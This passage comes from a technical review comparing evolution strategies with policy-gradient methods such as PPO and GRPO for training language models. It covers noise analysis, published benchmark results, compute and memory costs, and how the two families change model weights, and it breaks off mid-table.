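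They then varied the episode length H for two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, giving both methods 10,000 × H samples. Action noise did better in short episodes, but weight noise overtook it as episodes got longer, up to the 200 steps they report. The direction of this trend agrees with the theory. But the policies were linear, with only 16 and 102 weights, and the action-noise method perturbed only one action per episode. PPO with a good value function might have coped better with long episodes.

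### A hundred coin flips

A small example shows where the noise comes from. An agent makes 100 choices between heads and tails, and its score is the number of heads. Each choice has its own weight θ_t, and the probability of heads is 1/(1 + e^(−θ_t)). All the weights start at zero, so every choice is a fair coin flip and the gradient for each weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

With a baseline of 50, one episode gives the policy-gradient estimate

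(R − 50)·(a_t − 0.5),

where a_t is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The weight's own flip contributes (a_t − 0.5)², which is always exactly 0.25. The other 99 flips add a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √99, or about 2.5. The noise is therefore ten times the signal. Averaging about 100 episodes makes them equal, and getting the noise down to a tenth of the signal takes about 10,000.

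If each flip had its own reward, with a baseline of 0.5, the estimate would be (a_t − 0.5)·(a_t − 0.5) = 0.25 every time. All the noise in this example comes from not knowing which flips contributed to the score.

Now suppose ES perturbs the 100 weights with σ = 0.1 and somehow measures each copy's expected score exactly. For small σ, that score is 50 + 0.25·σ·Σ_s ε_s, so the estimate for weight t is

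0.25·ε_t·Σ_s ε_s.

This has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25 × √101, again about 2.5. The copies' expected scores vary much less than the scores of sampled episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 5. But ES divides by σ, which magnifies the differences tenfold and cancels the advantage.

In practice, ES can't measure the expected score exactly. If each copy plays one episode with random flips, the flips add noise with a standard deviation of 50 to the estimate. ES can avoid this noise by making the copies deterministic, so that each picks heads whenever its weight is positive. The noise is then about 12.5 times the signal, which is slightly worse than for the policy gradient.

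ES gains nothing from the length of this episode because each extra flip adds a weight. If instead all 100 flips shared one weight and only the first flip counted towards the score, the policy gradient would still mix the flip that mattered with 99 that didn't, so its noise would still be ten times its signal. ES would have only one weight to perturb, so with exact scores its noise would be 1.4 times its signal however many flips there were. The argument of Salimans and colleagues works for this kind of task.

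The opposite extreme is a single flip controlled by d redundant weights, where the probability of heads depends only on their sum divided by √d. The score changes only along the direction in weight space that raises all the weights equally. The policy gradient points exactly along this direction after a single flip, because backpropagation computes how each weight affects the choice. ES has to find the direction by trial, and its estimate has an average length of 0.25 along it, plus noise of length 0.25 × √(d − 1) spread over the d − 1 directions that don't affect the score.

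The table gives the ratio of noise to signal for a single trial.

| Task | Policy gradient | ES with exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flips, a weight for each, score is the number of heads | 10 | 10 |
| The same flips, with a reward for each | 0 | 10 |
| 100 flips sharing one weight, only the first counts | 10 | 1.4 |
| One flip controlled by 10,000 redundant weights | 0 | 100 |

ES has by far the worst estimate in the last row, but it still raises the probability of heads as reliably as if the policy had one weight, because moving along a direction that doesn't affect the score does no harm.

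### Why 30 copies can train billions of weights

ES has trained large models with far fewer evaluations than the general theory of optimisation would suggest. Qiu and colleagues succeeded with populations of 30, and Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model for 500 updates by scoring only 15,000 perturbed copies. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for optimising smooth convex functions, which have no false optima, from their values alone. The best such methods need about n times as many evaluations as methods that know the gradient, where n is the number of variables, so the factor would be 7 billion for a model with 7 billion weights. A 2026 lower bound proves that, over a wide range of accuracies, no such method can avoid this factor on the hardest functions.

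The score of a large network may depend on far fewer directions than the network has weights, unlike the hardest functions, which depend on every variable. Salimans and colleagues illustrated this with a regression in which every input appears twice. This doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder, and halving the learning rate and the noise variance makes ES behave exactly as before. (They halve the standard deviation in the paper, which seems to be a slip.) On Atari, they got slightly better average results with the larger of two networks.

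Real weights aren't perfectly redundant, so sideways movement does some harm. Dailey and colleagues calculated how far the model moves sideways by splitting each update into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. When scores are measured accurately and converted to z-scores, the part along the gradient has an average length of α, the learning rate. The perpendicular part has a length of α·√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the population size, so adding copies shortens only this part. With 7 billion weights and N = 30, the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill, which puts the update at an angle of 89.996° to the gradient.

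Sideways movement lowers the score only where the score curves downwards. Let g be the gradient, let Q be the matrix of downward curvatures, and let tr(Q) be the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If the copies' scores differ mainly because of the slope, the model of Dailey and colleagues gives an expected gain per update of about

α·‖g‖ − α²·tr(Q)/(2N).

A flat direction adds nothing to tr(Q), so a billion extra flat directions would make no difference.

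This formula also shows where the factor of n comes from. With the best choice of α, ES gains ‖g‖²/(2·tr(Q)) for each copy it evaluates. A step along the exact gradient gains at least ‖g‖²/(2L), where L is the largest curvature in any direction, so it gains about as much as tr(Q)/L evaluations. If the score curves equally in all n directions, that ratio is n, as in the worst case. If 100 directions hold nearly all the curvature, it is at most about 100. If the quadratic approximation is roughly right, the ratio for the 7-billion-weight model must have been in the thousands at most, since 15,000 evaluations were enough.

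The gain per copy depends only on α/N, so 15 copies with half the learning rate should do about as well per evaluation as 30. Cho and Han prove a related result for smooth scores without normalisation. If the total number of evaluations is fixed and the learning rate is proportional to N, the average movement and the accumulated noise don't depend on N, as long as the score is close to linear over the distance travelled. To some extent, N = 30 is only a choice about how to divide the evaluations between updates, but the total number ES needs is surprisingly small.

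Dailey and colleagues tested the formula on saved versions of their Sudoku model. For each of several population sizes N, they generated 30 independent updates and measured the change in score. The average gain rose with N and levelled off at around N = 30, while the updates kept getting shorter in proportion to 1/√N. They found the same pattern with a small image classifier. The formula implies that the levelling-off point depends on the learning rate, so it need not be near 30 in other settings.

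The size of the noise matters too. If σ is too small, erratic flips in individual answers hide the slope, more so with 50 problems than with 800. If σ is too large, curvature does. Dailey and colleagues treat the flips as measurement error with standard deviation σ_ξ and find that the best noise size is

σ* = (2σ_ξ²/tr(Q²))^(1/4).

In their experiments, the Sudoku score after 300 updates did fall off on both sides of an intermediate σ.

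### How many directions matter

The idea that fine-tuning involves few directions predates this use of ES. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that training a pretrained model in a small subspace of its weights can work as well as training all of them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more recent result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning with updates to only 13 parameters.

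These results show that moving a model's weights in a few directions is enough to improve it. For ES to work, the remaining billions of directions must also be nearly flat, because ES moves the weights in all of them. *Neural Thickets* suggests that both conditions hold, since pretraining leaves the model in a broad region of good weights and only a few directions matter for a given task.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that a small number of strongly curved directions govern fine-tuning and that this number doesn't grow in proportion to model size. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics, science questions and a test of common sense. For each model and task, they scored 240 randomly perturbed copies of the model and calculated the expected improvement from the best of N copies. The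 improvement levelled off at N of about 30 to 40, and larger models did not need more copies.

The levelling off is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The best of 30 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 60 is only 2.3 above it, however many weights the model has. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such diminishing returns are generic. Some improvements among 30 random directions are also to be expected, because when the score changes linearly with the weights, half of all directions raise it in any number of dimensions. Stronger evidence is that, with small enough noise, improvements were still easy to find in a model 14 times larger. If total curvature had grown much faster than the slope, nearly every perturbation of the larger model would have lowered its score.

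The same experiment doesn't explain how ES keeps working late in training, when every copy can score below the parent. But those low scores give a rough lower limit on the number of curved directions. Dailey and colleagues define the effective number of curved directions as (tr Q)²/tr(Q²), which equals r if r directions share the curvature equally. Their formulas imply that if the copies score k standard deviations below the parent on average, the effective number is at least 2k². The Sudoku copies ended up several standard deviations below, and a gap of four would mean at least 32 curved directions, which is more than a few but negligible compared with 7 billion parameters.

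Noise in weakly curved directions can still lower the score in a long training run. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 problems and found that its score on those same problems rose and then fell, under both ES and GRPO. They explain this with a quadratic model in which 16 of 128 directions are strongly curved. Training soon makes most of the available progress in those 16, while noise keeps building up in the other 112 and eventually lowers the score. Larger populations reduce the decline. They also suggest stopping early and reducing the noise during training.

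*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that ES on all the weights of a language model is ineffective and unstable, because random perturbations are almost perpendicular to the best direction and repeated updates can move the model far from its pretrained weights. Its method therefore searches only a small space built from directions already known to reduce the loss. The claim about perpendicular perturbations is correct and agrees with the ratio of 15,000 to 1. But near-perpendicular updates are not enough to make ES fail, since the 7-billion-weight models improved for most of 500 updates. Drift, which Hoy and colleagues have measured in real models, is a more serious concern for longer runs.

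### What small noise does and doesn't explain

Sarkar and colleagues proved that ES converges to the ordinary gradient when σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows. The length of the noise vector, about σ√d, then shrinks to zero, and all the copies end up so close to the centre that the score is nearly linear over them. The theorem allows jumps in the score, provided the score is smooth in some region around the current weights. It also assumes that neither the gradient nor the weight vector gets longer as d grows.

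An analysis of cubic functions shows the effect of larger noise. Only the cubic part causes an error, which is proportional to σ²d. As d grows, this error stays the same size if σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but it can grow without limit if σ shrinks more slowly.

For d = 7 billion and σ = 0.001, the noise vector has a length of about 84. This should be judged relative to the scale of the model's weights, though by itself it seems far too long for the theorem to apply. If a typical weight were 0.02, the weight vector would have a length of about 1,700, and the noise would be only 5% of that. It is unclear from the theorem whether 5% is small enough.

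It can't explain the small populations in any case, because it concerns the average over infinitely many copies, and an update from 30 copies can be almost perpendicular to that average. Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch required large populations.

### When copies get the same score

A population can also be too small because of how the developer scores the copies. Cho and Han studied mirrored pairs graded on the number of correct answers. If both copies in a pair get the same number right, the pair provides no information about direction. They estimate the probability of a tie as

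q ≈ 1/√(4π·B·p₀·(1 − p₀)·(1 − ρ)),

where B is the number of questions, p₀ is the model's accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same questions. Ties are common when there are few questions, when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, or when the copies succeed and fail on the same questions.

For a 1.5-billion-weight model answering 16 questions, the formula gives a tie probability, q, of 18.6%, and Cho and Han measured 19%. All N pairs tie with probability q^N, so using two pairs reduces the chance of an uninformative update to 3.6%. Across three model sizes and four batch sizes, the formula's average error was two percentage points, and at most five pairs were needed for a 95% chance of at least one useful difference.

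Two pairs should therefore have been nearly enough for the 1.5-billion-weight model. It still collapsed with z-scores because they turn any difference between two pairs into a full-sized step. Without normalisation, the updates shrink when the scores contain little information, and training improved the model in five of the six combinations of model and task that Cho and Han tried. In the sixth, the smallest model was too weak at mathematics to improve, but its performance held steady.

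These results explain some failures with very small populations and part of the contrast with earlier work in which a single pair was enough. That work scored the copies by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and such scores almost never tie. But ties can't explain why Dailey and colleagues needed about 30 copies for the largest gain per update, because they used 800 questions per copy. With that many questions, an accuracy of 50% and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives a tie probability of about 3%.

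### What remains unexplained

Nobody has shown directly that the score of a large language model has low effective dimension. Liang and colleagues did not measure the full set of curvatures, and much of the evidence is that small populations succeed, which is what low effective dimension is supposed to explain. Gasnikov and colleagues discuss effective dimension as a reason why gradient-free fine-tuning works, but they call it a hypothesis.

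The role of pretraining is also unclear. Pretraining would explain why fine-tuning a language model needs far fewer copies than training one from scratch. But Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights from a random start using only 16 copies, so small populations don't always require pretraining. The number of copies needed may depend as much on the difficulty of the task as on the starting weights.

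The theory also can't yet predict whether ES or a policy gradient will need less compute for a given language model. A response of 30,000 tokens may contain far fewer real decisions, because the model is nearly certain of many tokens, and a model with 7 billion weights may have far fewer directions that affect the score. The noise depends on these effective numbers, which developers don't know before training.

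## Measured performance and cost of the two families

On games and simulated robots, ES has come close to the performance of policy gradients by using more data but less computation on each piece of data. On language models, published comparisons differ on which family scores higher, and the result often depends on how well the researchers set up the policy-gradient baseline. ES has a clearer advantage in memory and communication, but it needs the model to generate many more responses.

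### Atari games and simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI compared ES on Atari games with the published results of A3C, a policy-gradient method that uses a value function and runs many copies of a game in parallel. One hour of ES took about as much computation as one day of A3C. With that budget, ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C's final performance on most games, but it used only about a third as much computation per piece of data because it does no backpropagation and trains no value function. ES also used less information, since it learned only from the total score for each episode, while A3C learned from points as the agent scored them.

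The results were similar on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to control robots. ES matched the policy-gradient method TRPO with at most 10 times as much data. By running 1,440 workers in parallel, it taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes, using up to 240 worker-hours in total. Some of the ES humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which was never seen with TRPO. Salimans and colleagues used the same settings for all the Atari games and another set for nearly all the MuJoCo tasks, so tuning for individual games can't explain the results.

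*Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) showed that an even simpler method could do well on MuJoCo. The method, Augmented Random Search, tests mirrored pairs of weight changes, keeps the most promising directions, and scales the step according to the spread of the scores. Its policies were linear, so each motor command was a weighted sum of sensor readings. Augmented Random Search needed no more data than the best policy-gradient methods of the time and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. This was partly a result about the benchmark, because few researchers had expected a linear policy to be enough. Mania and colleagues also repeated their experiments with hundreds of random seeds and found that scores varied widely between seeds. This meant that the common practice of comparing methods on a handful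 of runs was unreliable.

Later work on games did not produce a clear winner either. When Such and colleagues compared four methods on 13 Atari games, A3C got the best score on four. ES, DQN (which learns the value of each action) and their genetic algorithm got the best score on three each. More recently, Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL, their low-rank version of ES, on 16 game and control tasks, tuning each method separately for each task. EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven tasks, about as well on seven and worse on two, and it was often much faster.

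### Combining evolution with policy gradients

Two methods from 2018 aim to combine the data efficiency of policy gradients with the broad search of evolution. In *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, Khadka and Tumer run a genetic algorithm on a population of policy networks and save all of the networks' steps in a shared memory. They train a separate policy on this memory, using gradients and a value function. The algorithm periodically copies that policy into the population in place of the weakest member. The copy survives and has offspring if it scores well; otherwise, selection removes it.

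CEM-RL, by Pourchot and Sigaud, combines the two more closely. In each generation it draws a set of policies from a bell curve over the weights. Half of them take gradient steps guided by a value function, and then all the policies play complete episodes. The best-scoring half set the centre and spread of the next bell curve. A harmful gradient step does little damage, because the policy that took it scores badly and is left out when the next curve is set.

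Both hybrids generally did better than their components on MuJoCo. One exception was the Swimmer robot, on which CEM-RL did much worse than evolution alone. But the value functions in these experiments learned from a reward at every step, so the results don't show how well the hybrids would work with only a final score. For language models, the closest equivalent so far is training with GRPO and ES one after the other, as Ba and colleagues did.

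### Countdown

The best-known language-model result in favour of ES comes from Qiu and colleagues. They trained seven models on 200 Countdown problems and tested them on another 2,000. Every method used 3 million scored responses, which for ES came from 500 updates × 30 model copies × 200 problems.

| Model | Before training | Best policy-gradient result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
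| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES scored highest on all seven models with the same settings. Qiu and colleagues state that they tuned every policy-gradient run separately, but their appendix describes tuning only for PPO and one implementation of GRPO. For those, they tried four combinations of KL penalty and learning rate. For the other implementation of GRPO and for Dr. GRPO, they used the default settings of VERL, a widely used training library. For six of the seven models, the strongest baseline was one of these untuned runs.

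Results also depended heavily on the software. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 13.9% in one implementation and 27.8% in the other, with eight responses per prompt in both. That difference is more than twice ES's lead over the best baseline for the same model.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at UC Berkeley with the ES code of Qiu and colleagues and GRPO from VERL. They also used 200 training examples per task and gave both methods the same number of responses. The two studies share two models.

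| Countdown accuracy | ES, Qiu and colleagues | Best policy gradient, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 31.0% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, ES scored about the same as before, but GRPO's score more than doubled. This suggests the original GRPO baseline was weak, at least for that model. The absolute scores aren't strictly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation score reached during training, while Qiu and colleagues report the ES test score after a fixed number of updates.

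Abdi and colleagues also trained both models on three sets of mathematics problems. Across these and Countdown, GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, most of them by 3 to 4 points, and ES won the other by 1.4 points. They describe ES as close to GRPO overall, which is fair except on Countdown with the Llama model, where GRPO led by 22 points.

### Mathematics and puzzles

For mathematics, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES and compared it with three published models that other teams had trained with GRPO, PPO and Dr. GRPO. Three saved versions of the ES model averaged 46%, 48% and 47% over five benchmarks. The published models averaged 45%, 41% and 50%, and the model before training averaged 27%.

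These results show that ES can compete, but they don't establish which method is better. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they chose which versions of the ES model to present by their scores on the test benchmarks. The PPO model was trained on different data. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

ES also made large gains on two kinds of puzzle that the starting models almost never solved. On ARC-AGI, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids, a 14-billion-weight model went from 0.2% to 29.5%. On 4×4 Sudoku, a 3-billion-weight model went from about 2% to between 66% and 70% (the paper gives different figures in different places). There was no policy-gradient run on either puzzle, so the gains don't show that ES works better than policy-gradient methods on them.

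The Sudoku run also required a lot of computation. In each of its 2,500 updates, 32 copies of the model answered 800 puzzles each, for a total of 64 million responses. That is twelve times the number of episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though the Sudoku model was far smaller and its answers were short.

### EGGROLL and GRPO

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL and GRPO using the same hardware and training time for both. On Countdown, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method for eight hours on one GPU, after automatically searching for good settings for each. EGGROLL scored 35% and GRPO 23%. EGGROLL also scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs.

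The choice of model favoured EGGROLL. The experiments used RWKV-7, a recurrent model that keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, whereas a Transformer's memory use grows with every token. The memory saved allowed EGGROLL to process more than 1,000 responses at a time, compared with 64 for GRPO. EGGROLL therefore processed at least ten times as many responses in the same eight hours. Some of the difference may come from the implementation, because a GRPO system can also generate a large batch and then train on it in small pieces.

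Decoding may also have favoured EGGROLL. EGGROLL's copies always chose the most likely token during training, and the final test used the same rule for both methods. GRPO has to sample tokens during training because it learns from differences between responses, so it optimised the average score of sampled responses but was tested without sampling.

The two methods tied when used to train a Transformer. Sarkar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems using the gradient-free method with a population of 2,048. They compared their results with policy-gradient results from another paper, matching settings such as the prompt and the maximum response length.

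| Benchmark | Before training | EGGROLL | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.2% | 75.8% | 67.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4% | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| AMC | 33.7% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Minerva Math | 21.7% | 31.3% | 40.1% |
| Average | 28.0% | 41.4% | 41.4% |

Sarkar and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight RWKV model with EGGROLL only, because GRPO's optimiser needed too much memory. Twelve hours of training on 32 processors raised the model's score from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more reliable because they used AIME 2024 to choose the best version of the model.

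Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal computation rather than equal time, using 32 perturbed copies for ES and eight responses per prompt for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder mathematics. In both settings, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more on average, while ES did better when the model had many attempts at each question. They argue for ES, so their finding that GRPO was ahead on single answers is more convincing.

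### Agents that act over many turns

If long episodes favour ES, as the theory suggests, it should have an advantage in training agents that act over many turns. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Sudoku game in which the agent fills at most one cell per turn and gets a score only at the end. They varied the number of empty cells, and therefore the minimum number of turns needed to win, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 32 puzzles of each length. Their version of ES starts with large noise and gradually reduces it.

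| Share of puzzles solved | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO, cautious sampling | 80% | 45% | 30% |
| GRPO, full sampling | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| ES, constant noise | 85% | 55% | 43% |
| ES, shrinking noise | 90% | 63% | 53% |

PPO was best at 5 turns, GRPO at 10 and ES at 15, as the theory predicts. But each length had only 32 test puzzles, so ES's 12.5-point lead at 15 turns amounts to four puzzles. The spread Zheng and colleagues report comes from repeating the evaluation three times, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with a new training run.

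Most of that lead also came from shrinking the noise. With constant noise, as in the method of Qiu and colleagues, ES was only 2 points ahead of GRPO. The way GRPO sampled its training responses made a bigger difference. Switching from cautious sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens, to full sampling, which allows all tokens, raised GRPO's result by 10 points at 15 turns and by 23 at 10 turns.

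The longer puzzles were also harder, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight have identical scores and so give GRPO no learning signal, compared with about 3% at a success rate of 64%. To separate length from difficulty, an experiment would need long puzzles that the starting model solves as often as short ones.

Zheng and colleagues found larger differences when they trained the same model to use tools. ES used 16 copies and about half as much computation as GRPO.

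| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python, 100 problems | 63.0% | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| AIME 2026 with Python, 30 problems | 55.8% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Questions about document images, 100 questions | 40.3% | 48.0% | 52.5% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that ES suits agents, though it covers one model, and GRPO's small gain on AIME may reflect a poor setup. It also isn't independent of the work by Ba and colleagues, because the two papers share three authors. Most reports that ES performs better come from teams introducing their own version of it. Abdi and colleagues, who had no version of their own to promote, found GRPO slightly ahead.

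On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks, ES raised the success rate of a 27-billion-weight model from 29.5% to 36.2%. Zheng and colleagues didn't run GRPO on this benchmark because training all the model's weights with it was impractical on their four processors.

### Computation and time

ES can use more responses for the same amount of computation because it doesn't need backpropagation. For each response, backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as the model needs to process the response once.

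| Computation per response | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the response | 1 | 1 |
| Recomputing its token probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 0 | 2 |
| Running the reference model for the KL penalty | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 or 5 |

For the same computation, ES can score four or five times as many responses as GRPO, so 32 copies for ES and eight responses for GRPO make a fair match. Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same number of responses, which let GRPO use several times as much computation as ES and in that respect favoured GRPO.

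Zheng and colleagues' measurements on four H100 processors agree with this count. They report computation in exaFLOPs, each a billion billion arithmetic operations.

| Sudoku training | GRPO computation | ES computation | GRPO time | ES time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 10 turns | 7.6 | 6.3 | 13.1 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 15 turns | 10.9 | 9.4 | 19.0 hours | 9.4 hours |

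ES took about half as long for nearly the same amount of arithmetic. ES can be fast partly because it can run on heavily optimised software built for serving models to users. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, adapted such software for a related gradient-free method. A complete training step on a 14-billion-weight model took 1.16% longer than the same amount of ordinary model use.

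The count excludes the resources used to run the environment. Generating four times as many responses also requires four times as many test runs, web sessions or tool calls. When these are slow or expensive, ES can lose its advantage. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) gives the resources needed to sample trajectories as one reason gradient-free training is difficult for language-model agents.

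ES needs much more compute when the model is trained from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way with a population of about a million. It predicted text slightly better than a Transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, but training it took around 180 times as many processor-hours.

ES software is still improving quickly, so speed comparisons soon go out of date. Kaya and Hashemi's changes to EGGROLL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 65.9% to 80.0% with the same training time. That gain is larger than most of the differences between ES and GRPO described above.

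### Memory and communication

The largest measured advantage of ES is in memory. For the 4-billion-weight Sudoku model, Zheng and colleagues report that ES needs 8.4 gigabytes, GRPO 58.9, and PPO, which also needs a value function, 89.4. The Adam optimiser keeps two extra numbers for every weight, on top of what backpropagation has to store.

The 8.4 gigabytes are roughly what the weights alone need at two bytes each. A model also needs memory for the text it is generating, so the ratio in practice is smaller than seven to one. These figures are also for GRPO training all the weights. LoRA, which can learn as well as full training, needs optimiser memory only for the weights it adds. None of the comparisons above tested ES against GRPO with LoRA at equal memory. Policy gradients with LoRA might therefore be able to train a 27-billion-weight model on four processors after all.

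Even so, ES can train all the weights of fairly large models on modest hardware. Kaya and Hashemi needed only two H100 processors to train a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics.

In theory, the two families differ most in how much data machines must exchange. Sarkar and colleagues reduce each mirrored pair of copies to a single result (better, worse or equal) and pack five results into one byte. The scores of a million copies then fit in about 100 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for one gradient of a 7-billion-weight model. Not every ES system achieves this saving. The same team's software for Transformers computes the update in one place and sends the new weights to every copy of the model, because fast connections between the processors make this practical.

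### What leading developers use

Developers of leading language models train the weights with policy gradients, as far as their publications show. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues described the current methods for training models after pretraining as "exclusively gradient-based", and Qiu and colleagues call reinforcement learning the predominant choice. DeepSeek uses GRPO, and OpenAI used PPO in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Companies that keep their methods private often say that they use reinforcement learning without naming the algorithm.

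Research on ES for language models comes mainly from universities and Cognizant AI Lab, with some co-authors at NVIDIA and Huawei. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is also evolutionary, but it doesn't change a model's weights. Developers have spent years building software and expertise around policy gradients, while ES for large language models is new, so the preference for policy gradients isn't strong evidence that they work better.

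## How the trained models differ at equal scores

At similar accuracy on the training task, ES changes a model's weights much more than GRPO does. Most of that change is random drift, which can damage abilities the training task doesn't use, at least when the population is small. GRPO usually leaves those abilities intact but makes the model's answers less varied. As a result, GRPO-trained models tend to do better when they get one attempt at each problem, while ES-trained models tend to do better when they get many.

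### Similar accuracy from very different weights

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes/no questions about short texts (BoolQ). Each task had 200 training examples. They ran GRPO without its KL penalty, so neither method had an explicit constraint keeping the trained model near the starting model.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
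|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

They then trained one model on the four tasks in turn. They used 100 ES updates per task because 300 made the model clearly worse at the earlier tasks. After each task, they measured how far the weights had moved from the starting model, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

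| After training on | ES distance | GRPO distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 1.15 | 107 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 1.65 | 91 |
| BoolQ | 173.0 | 1.84 | 94 |

Despite this difference, no region of bad weights separates the two solutions. Hoy and colleagues tested models a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Accuracy changed smoothly, and the intermediate models often matched or beat both original models.

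They also moved the original model in the direction of each solution. Accuracy rose steeply over a very short distance in GRPO's direction and fell soon after the point where GRPO's training had ended. It rose slowly over a much longer distance in the ES direction. Moving in the ES direction did about as much harm on tests unrelated to the training as moving in a random direction. GRPO's direction did more harm per unit of distance, but GRPO's solution is only about a hundredth as far from the original model as the ES solution.

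### Signal and random drift

Hoy and colleagues explain these results by splitting the ES weight change into two parts, signal and drift. The signal is the part that gradient ascent would also produce, and it lies in the directions that affect the score. The drift is a random walk through all directions, including those that don't affect the score, as in the coin-flip example.

The size of the drift follows from the length of a single ES update, which is about α·√(d/N) whatever the scores are. Nearly all of that length is movement in random directions. The random steps of different updates are unrelated, so their squared lengths add up, and after T updates the expected squared distance is

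E[‖θ_T − θ₀‖²] = α²·T·d/N.

Here θ₀ and θ_T are the weights before and after training, α is the learning rate, T is the number of updates, d is the number of weights and N is the population size. The noise size σ matters only through α, which Hoy and colleagues set to σ/2.

For Hoy and colleagues' model, α = 0.00075, d is 4.02 billion and N = 30. The formula predicts distances of 86.8, 122.8, 150.4 and 173.7 after 100, 200, 300 and 400 updates, all within 1% of the measured values. In a separate run of 500 updates, the squared distance grew very close to linearly, at 96.4% of the predicted rate. Hoy and colleagues suggest that the shortfall comes from directions that matter for the task, where curvature limits the random walk.

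The signal can be tiny compared with the drift and still train the model, because the signal adds up over successive updates while the drift partly cancels. The large drift also explains why the ES and GRPO changes are nearly at right angles. If the ES change after Countdown consisted of GRPO's entire change, of length 1, plus drift in unrelated directions, the angle between the two would be 89.3°. The straight line between the solutions then runs mostly along directions that don't affect the task, so accuracy is unlikely to drop much along it.

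### Does ES erase earlier abilities?

Drift that doesn't harm the training task may still harm performance on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a situation. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the drop under ES to its weight changes, which were about a thousand times larger than GRPO's and spread across nearly all the weights. GRPO barely changed about 95% of the weights.

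This result comes from one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities. GRPO also used a small KL penalty, and ES did not. The penalty can't fully explain the difference, though, because Hoy and colleagues left it out and still found one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Before training | ES, after four tasks | GRPO, after four tasks |
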